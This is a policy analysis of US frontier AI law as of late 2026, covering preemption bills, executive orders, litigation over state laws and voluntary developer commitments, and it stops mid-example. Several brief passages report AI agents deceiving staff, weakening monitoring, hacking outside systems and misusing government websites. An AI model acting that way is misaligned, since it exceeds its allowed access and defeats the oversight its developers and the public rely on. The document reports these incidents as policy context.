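The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a duty of care that no state frontier law imposes. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts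 to test models.

The draft would override state AI laws, but the senators had not published any text, so the wording that would trigger preemption, the savings clause and any sunset were unknown. "State AI laws" could mean almost everything the 2025 moratorium covered or only the three subjects in the FRONTIER Act. The treatment of lawsuits is especially important because if only the federal government could enforce the duty of care, and the bill also displaced state negligence law, people injured by a model could have fewer remedies than they have now.

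In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen called for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that would let states add further rules. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that supports the FRONTIER Act, also signed the letter.

### The November proposals

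Two House proposals announced after the midterm elections would set a minimum federal standard and preserve stronger state laws. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to a press release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

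This kind of clause requires someone to decide which law is stronger. Deadlines are easy to compare. For example, California's 15-day limit for incident reports is weaker than the 72-hour limit in the July bill, which New York and Illinois match. Audits are harder to compare because a state might require audits of more companies but have its auditors check fewer things. Congress would need to specify whether courts should compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. Trigger words and any sunset would also need to be checked in the final bill texts.

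A floor could also upset the bargain behind the earlier bills. Bullock describes the June draft as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted serious federal oversight and Trahan accepted broad preemption. If states can exceed the federal standard, developers lose much of the uniformity that attracted supporters of preemption to the bargain. But the revision gives groups like those behind the September letter one of the main things they asked for.

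### One national standard or preemption issue by issue

The sponsors of the July bill argue that developers need one set of rules. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters said the bill would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Trahan's office argued in June that the federal government could implement the frontier rules better than the states. It also said letting state attorneys general enforce them would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure".

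Bullock would have Congress displace state law one issue at a time. If Congress creates a strong federal system for audits, transparency and incident reports on catastrophic risk, he thinks it would be reasonable to displace state rules on those subjects. He opposes using that system to justify displacing state laws on other subjects, such as child safety. His reasons are partly political, because a bill that overrides popular child-safety laws without replacing them will attract opponents who don't object to its frontier AI provisions.

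He is more concerned about laws that states have not yet written. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to respond as models become more capable and their risks become harder to deny. Even a three-year ban would block new laws on model development in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If Congress then failed to update its own rules, the country could be left with a framework designed for the models of 2026.

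The July version of the FRONTIER Act is close to the exchange Bullock recommends, since it would set federal rules on three subjects and displace state rules on roughly the same three. But its preemption would never expire, which makes his concern about future laws more serious.

The patchwork argument is also weaker for this bill than for the June draft. The FRONTIER Act would displace three laws that share most of their wording, while leaving in place the more varied state laws on training data, hiring and chatbots. The best justification for the bill is that it would prevent later state frontier rules, which could differ more. Whether that benefit justifies a permanent ceiling depends on how likely Congress is to keep the federal rules up to date.

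### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act was a draft for public comment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, and had recorded no further action by early September. Trahan's November revision updates that bill, the SAFE AI Act is an outline, and the Senate draft had no public text when its terms were reported in September.

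These bills will expire if they have not passed both houses by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and the bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

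## Attempts to displace state AI law without Congress

Congress has not displaced any state AI law, so the Trump administration has tried to do so with powers that federal agencies already hold. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 11, 2025), sets out its plan. In it, Trump argued that fifty sets of state rules burden companies, particularly start-ups, and that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. He promised action against the "most onerous and excessive laws" until Congress sets a national standard.

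A draft of the executive order that leaked in November 2025 blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The signed order names only the Colorado law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, took the change to mean that federal action against SB 53 was still probable but no longer virtually certain.

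### What each agency had to deliver

The order cannot displace state law by itself, so it assigns tasks to federal agencies, most of which missed their deadlines. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for WLF (2026), reviewed their progress on June 22.

| Task | Legal power cited in the order | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | None specified | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
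| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Statute on Commerce's communications and information duties | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 |
| Commerce Department conditions on broadband money | Statute that created the broadband program | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | None specified | 90 days after the Commerce list | On hold in June, awaiting the list |
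| FTC statement on preemption | FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposal published July 1 |

March 11 was only the deadline for Commerce to publish its list, though some accounts give it as the publication date. It is unclear whether the department published the list in the second half of 2026. Jung thought the administration had changed its strategy by then and was looking to Congress, where it had sent its legislative framework in March.

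### The task force and the Colorado case

The task force relies on the Justice Department's existing power to sue. The Attorney General's memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), allows suits over state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are unlawful for any other reason.

The argument that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws has little basis, since there are hardly any federal regulations on AI development. Bullock adds that if a costly state law were plausibly preempted already, the companies it affects could sue without the department's help.

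The department relied on the catch-all ground in its first case. Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, and required their developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the law. On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

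The department objected to the law's requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex. The usual argument is that a company can even out such results only by taking race or sex into account. The department also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

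A court order blocked enforcement a few days later, and Jung's WLF article counts it as the task force's first victory. But the state had already agreed to pause enforcement, so the order is weak evidence of how the equal-protection argument would fare in a contested case. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law, had criticized it and supported broad federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

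Colorado soon replaced the law with a narrower one. The original rules were "already repealed" by July 13, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). It is unclear how the suit formally ended. Courts normally dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot, so a court may never rule on the equal-protection claim.

The department could not easily reuse this argument against the frontier laws, which don't regulate outcomes by race or sex. In Colorado, it also joined a private plaintiff's suit, which the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General do in certain equal-protection cases. Jung expects the department to have a harder time with cases it brings alone.

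The order exempts state child-safety laws only from the legislative recommendation that Trump requested for Congress. Bullock points out that the task force could still challenge these laws in court and agencies could withhold grants over them, although child safety is popular enough that officials might choose not to.

### Conditions on broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. By March 2026 about $21 billion of it was going toward building networks, according to S&P Global. The order targets most of the rest, known as non-deployment funds. It directed Commerce to make states with laws on the "onerous" list ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

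Congress can attach conditions to money it gives the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, but it also set limits. The spending must serve the general welfare, and its conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting. The conditions should also relate to the program's purpose and must not require the state to violate the Constitution. The financial pressure must not be so great that it becomes compulsion.

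A condition about AI laws would have trouble meeting the clarity and relevance requirements. The federal government allocated the BEAD money to states in 2023, under a statute that set no condition about regulating AI. To connect the two, the order claims that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. Bullock finds this implausible. A rule requiring an AI company to publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on the ability to lay cable.

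Bullock also thinks the condition may be unconstitutionally coercive, but that argument looks weaker. When the Supreme Court found a spending condition coercive in 2012, states stood to lose Medicaid money worth more than 10% of their entire budgets. An even split of $21 billion among the 56 states and territories in the program would give each about $375 million in one-time funding.

States have a more basic objection, which is that Congress enacted the condition in *Dole*, whereas here the executive branch would be adding its own. The Transportation Department did something similar when it made its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

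The BEAD statute gives Commerce some protection that the Transportation Department lacked. It exempts the program's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency action. In suits brought under the BEAD statute itself, courts can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would probably have to argue that Commerce had acted outside the statute altogether, so that these limits didn't apply. Bullock gives them "at least a decent chance" of winning.

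Even if the states would eventually win, the prospect of waiting years for the money could discourage some from passing AI laws. But the threat is poorly suited to deterring frontier laws. Bullock cites an argument by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small conservative states with many rural residents need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to do without it.

The order also told every federal agency to consider similar conditions for its discretionary grants but set no deadline. A state that already had a disfavored law could stay eligible by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while receiving the money. These grants total more than $250 billion a year. Each program has its own statute, so courts might allow the condition for some grants and reject it for others.

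### Preemption by the FCC and the FTC

The instruction that matters most for SB 53 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If valid, such a standard could displace much of all three frontier laws.

A court would first ask where Congress gave the FCC this power. The Communications Act lets the commission regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear wording from Congress before accepting an agency's claim to authority over a major new area. Even some supporters of preemption think the FCC would lose. Bullock quotes one, Lawrence Spiwak, calling the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

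The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is in a stronger position because its ban on deceptive practices already covers AI companies. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement about AI systems that produce deliberately distorted answers. Moriarty (2026) noted in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposed statement appeared almost four months late. The comment period closed on July 31.

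Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's argument in detail. According to the FTC, AI companies lead people to believe that their systems will try to answer accurately and do what the user asked, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives its customers. Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception. The FTC considers a state law that requires such secret steering "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission's main example is Colorado's law, including the revised version.

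A company can, however, avoid deceiving users by telling them what its system aims to do. The FTC accepts this if the disclosure is prominent and the company's marketing doesn't contradict it. The company could then obey both state and federal law, so the two would not directly conflict. The FTC could still argue that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to federal policy because they push companies toward changes that are hard to disclose fully.

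No court had tested this theory when Arnold & Porter wrote in July. Bullock knew of no earlier case in which the FTC had used its deception rule to preempt state consumer-protection or civil rights laws. A policy statement generally can't preempt state law by itself, although a company could cite it in court.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the commission cannot preempt AI laws that Congress has left in place. EFF also argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the commission decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment from 21 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

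Even if the FTC's theory succeeded, it would barely affect the frontier laws, which don't tell a company what answers its model should give.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly forbids states to favor their own businesses over those from elsewhere. The frontier laws don't do that, and SB 53 falls heavily on California's own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

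Trump's order claims that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court addressed that objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Farmers in those states had to change their practices or lose California's market. The Court upheld the law, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because of its effects on business elsewhere.

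Opponents of state AI laws therefore rely on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's requirement that a company pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state. The Court held that even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally is invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has used this test to argue that laws like New York's RAISE Act impose real costs while probably doing little for safety.

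Bullock expects this argument to fail. Whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens is a policy judgment, and he doubts that judges would replace the New York legislature's view with their own. He also notes that the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's rule from safety legislation, an area where it has long accepted local regulation.

Bullock goes a little too far in reading *Ross* as generally limiting the doctrine to purposeful discrimination. Six of the nine justices wrote that courts can still apply the *Pike* test to laws that don't discriminate, and four would have let the pork producers' case continue. But a *Pike* challenge to the three frontier laws would be weak because the laws are so similar and demand mostly paperwork. It would be stronger if a dozen states had incompatible audit rules.

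### Compelled speech and the California case

The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to the frontier laws because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are usually lenient when a state makes a company disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products and the requirement isn't too burdensome, but they are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion.

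In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found part of a state social media law probably unconstitutional. That part required large platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court objected that this made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

xAI has raised a compelled-speech claim against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. It also argued that the law takes its trade secrets. A federal district court refused to block the law with a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed. California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.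 Refusing a preliminary injunction does not settle whether a law is constitutional, so xAI could lose this appeal and still win the case later.

A victory for California would only partly help SB 53. Reports that a model caused an injury or escaped its developer's control consist mostly of facts, as do summaries of training data. A safety framework requires more judgment, because a developer must explain when it would consider a model dangerous enough to pose a catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that this explanation is an opinion on a disputed subject, like a platform's definition of hate speech. California could reply that the developer is only describing its own procedures and may choose its own thresholds.

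### Prospects for a suit against the frontier laws

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. It is less certain whether anyone has sued over the New York or Illinois law. Neither law was in force yet, so a challenger would have had little reason to hurry.

All three laws would probably survive most of a federal challenge. The commerce argument is weak, the Colorado argument doesn't fit these laws, and no existing federal regulation clearly conflicts with them. The duty to publish risk assessments and safety frameworks is the most vulnerable to a challenge. A court that objected to it could probably strike it down and leave the incident reporting rules in force. Losing it would still be serious, because Illinois's audits and much of the enforcement in all three states depend on a company having a published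 framework to follow.

The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after Trump signed it. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found in June that states were passing more AI laws, but with a narrower focus than before. He attributed the narrower focus largely to governors who had blocked broader bills as too hard on the industry. On December 1, the industry association CCIA (2026) reported that state regulation of AI had expanded in 2026.

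## Voluntary commitments and voluntary federal testing

Without a statute on frontier models, the federal government deals with their developers mainly by agreement. Developers have promised to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and let outsiders check their work. They have made these promises to two presidents, to foreign governments and to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. No statute penalizes a developer for breaking them, though a false promise can sometimes violate other laws.

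### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. For example, they promised to have experts try to break their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

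At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. A few developers already had such a framework. The Seoul promise led more developers to adopt one, and the state frontier laws later made the practice compulsory.

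Some signatories missed the deadline. Twenty companies had signed by March 2025, and in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) METR counted twelve that had published frameworks. Google was one of the twelve, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month and took weeks to publish a safety report on it. In August, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

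### Scores on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

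A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights well, because the study could credit only what companies had made public, and they have good reason to hide security details from thieves. But a company can publish an outside auditor's certificate without explaining how its defenses work, and outsiders have few other ways to check the promise to protect weights. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which signed the commitments but don't build the most powerful models, so a promise about those models means less for them.

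Nobody appears to have scored the 2026 promises in the same way. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* against its own standards rather than their promises. No company earned better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements give government staff access to the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed on May 5, 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology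 (NIST).

The May agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is useful because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

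A developer that declined to renew its agreement would break no law, and CAISI cannot block a release. Its influence depends on its expertise and on whether people trust its findings, and both came into question in the fall of 2026. In May, CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI.

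By November 8, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On November 24 it did ask for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure the extra ability a model gives its user. But the public can't learn from a document on methods what CAISI found when it tested a particular model.

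"SI" stands for "super intelligence". In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The administration created a second route for early testing with Executive Order 14409. It had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

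1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days.
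4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who will get the model next.

The last step is meant to give defenders a head start. Access to a powerful model before its public release gives a bank or water utility time to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers use the same model to look for them.

The order defines a "covered frontier model" by its skill at cyber operations, not by the computing power used to train it, so the term differs from "frontier model" in the state laws. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered, although the state laws treat this as a catastrophic risk.

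The order's 30 days of government access come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on March 1, the partners might receive it on March 31, and the public would have to wait longer. The order does not limit the time between release to the partners and release to the public.

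The order also says that nothing in its section on model testing authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part.

Lawyers nevertheless advised companies to take the order seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" it creates. The firm also called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, overlooking the agreements CAISI had signed four weeks earlier.

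### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework for steps three and four by the August 1 deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Although the tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents. On September 10 CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework, and it appears to remain unpublished.

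Some of the framework's scope became known after officials met more than ten companies at the White House on August 4. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by Gao Ya for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Two people familiar with the meeting said that for the time being the government would not seek tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Only the companies at the meeting would learn the details. They were still discussing whether to meet again to settle some details, so the framework may not have been completely final.

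The exclusion of open-weight models is a large gap. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can add safeguards later or shut the model down. A developer that releases the weights can do neither once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open models, saying that such models increase competition and help defenders.

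The secrecy also affects companies unequally. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. A company that was not at the meeting could not read the terms it might later have to follow, while three of its largest competitors had already reviewed a draft.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a roughly one-page document known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them.

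The document says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure that models don't hack into systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
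- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The last layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the staff running the controls might have learned of those warnings.

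The audit is less demanding than the one Illinois will require from 2028. Unlike the Illinois law, the four layers don't define independence or call for publication, so a company could fail its audit without the public or the government finding out.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies commit to them either way.

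Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity is as good a reason to doubt a company's own assurances as it is to doubt that outside audits will work well.

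The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the pact had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the pact as a path toward self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers.

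### If a developer breaks its word

The September commitment does not name anyone to decide whether a signatory has broken it, and the signatories would find it hard to agree on what counts as a breach. On October 20, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding work. The commitment calls for controls on this sort of behavior. One could treat the incident as a failure of the controls, or its discovery and disclosure as evidence that they worked.

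The FTC's ban on deceptive practices offers some help, since it can apply to a company that tells customers about safeguards it doesn't have. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, their safeguards and their marketing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The agency would still have to show that a broken promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult for a promise about board committees.

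California's SB 53 is more direct because the state's Attorney General could sue a large developer that copied the four layers into its safety framework and then ignored them. The September commitment includes no request that companies add the layers to their frameworks. Developers also have some interest in leaving these promises out of their frameworks and in citing them to lawmakers as a reason not to legislate.

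### The task force created in October

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and said it would assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson therefore helps shape the administration's policy toward the developers while his agency investigates two of them.

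Meanwhile, existing agencies continued to issue guidance. On October 16, CAISI, CISA and an NSA office published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. According to Lau and colleagues, the agencies urged developers to limit the tools and networks that agents can access and to prevent agents from accessing the systems that monitor them. OpenAI's disclosure four days later concerned a failure to keep agents out of monitoring systems.

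### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and how voluntary the arrangement is

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing power, the Commerce Department's export-control office used a different power to issue a directive to Anthropic. The company then withdrew its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Export-control law lets the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can also treat sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to stop serving both, which could explain why American customers also lost access to the models under an export directive.

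Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Gao reported that officials approved access case by case. The June order describes a similar process, but the framework for it did not yet exist.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been under testing agreements with the government since 2024, but these did not protect Anthropic from a compulsory order or OpenAI from a request it would have found hard to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of "soft compliance". In her view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

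Her description fits early access better than it fits the September commitment. Officials have shown that they can keep a model off the market, so developers have a strong reason to give them early access. Officials have not shown the same willingness to punish a company for weak internal controls or a missing audit. At the September announcement, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

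Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no private company can match. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help a foreign military may learn more from the NSA than from its own tests.

Anthropic may also be a special case. It was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk, so the June directive could have reflected that dispute as well as the danger of the models. Anthropic later warned investors to expect "disproportionate government scrutiny". By December it was again selling a Fable model, version 5.2, to the public.

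Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluated models and questioned its grounds for restricting Anthropic. They wanted Congress to write public rules to replace the administration's changing instructions. Until someone publishes the criteria, a developer with a new model cannot know what would lead the department to issue another directive like this, or whether 30 days of early access would prevent it.

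## How voluntary commitments and preemption affect each other

A state legislature can turn a developer's voluntary commitment into a legal duty, and Congress can make it voluntary again by preempting the state law. Voluntary commitments influence whether legislatures act, and state laws give companies a reason to ask Congress for a federal law. Even without a law on frontier AI, a published commitment has some legal force, because a company that breaks it may have deceived its customers.

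### Promises that became law

Developers first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers sixteen months after the Seoul promise. Bullock found that the June House draft later took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from SB 53.

Legislators writing rules for a new technology often don't know what is feasible. If several companies already publish frameworks, legislators can read them, and the industry can't easily argue that publishing one is impossible. A company that keeps its promise also has a reason to want a law that binds competitors that don't. Anthropic, which already had a framework, supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

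SB 53 makes each large developer's framework binding and bars the developer from misstating its compliance, although the legislative tracker PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a developer can still remove a test it no longer wants to run if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The executive branch has tried to act more quickly. After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had misused government websites, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix such incidents immediately, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Congress has passed no frontier AI statute to back that mandate, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

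### How preemption can undo this

If Congress displaced SB 53 without replacing it, the frameworks would still be on the companies' websites, and some companies would probably keep following them. But California could no longer penalize a company for departing from its framework, and a company could delete its framework without explanation. The 2025 moratorium would have had this effect.

The Trump administration has tried to remove state laws through its December 2025 order and has collected promises from companies through the September 2026 Joint Commitment. Duball calls that commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which he says Trump continues to oppose. If both efforts succeeded and Congress passed nothing else, the companies' promises would remain, but the state laws that now make some of them enforceable would be gone.

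### Promises that forestall a law

Companies may also make promises to reduce the demand for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled this strategy in the case of pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998), which the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. The reasoning applies to any industry that expects regulation.

The model has three stages. First, companies decide how much to restrain themselves. Second, the public sees their choice and decides whether to organize and lobby for a law. If it does, the companies lobby against the law, and the government sets a rule somewhere between what the two sides want. Third, the companies sell their products under whatever restraints now apply. Lobbying is expensive, so companies can prevent a campaign by offering less restraint than the law would have required.

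A simplified example shows how much less. Suppose a campaign would win a law requiring ten safety measures, each worth $10 million to the public and costing the industry $8 million. The campaign would cost the public $40 million, and opposing it would cost the industry $10 million.

- If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns, because it can gain $100 million for $40 million. The industry pays $80 million for the measures and $10 million for lobbying.
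- If the industry adopts five measures voluntarily, a law would add five more, worth $50 million. The campaign is still worth its cost.
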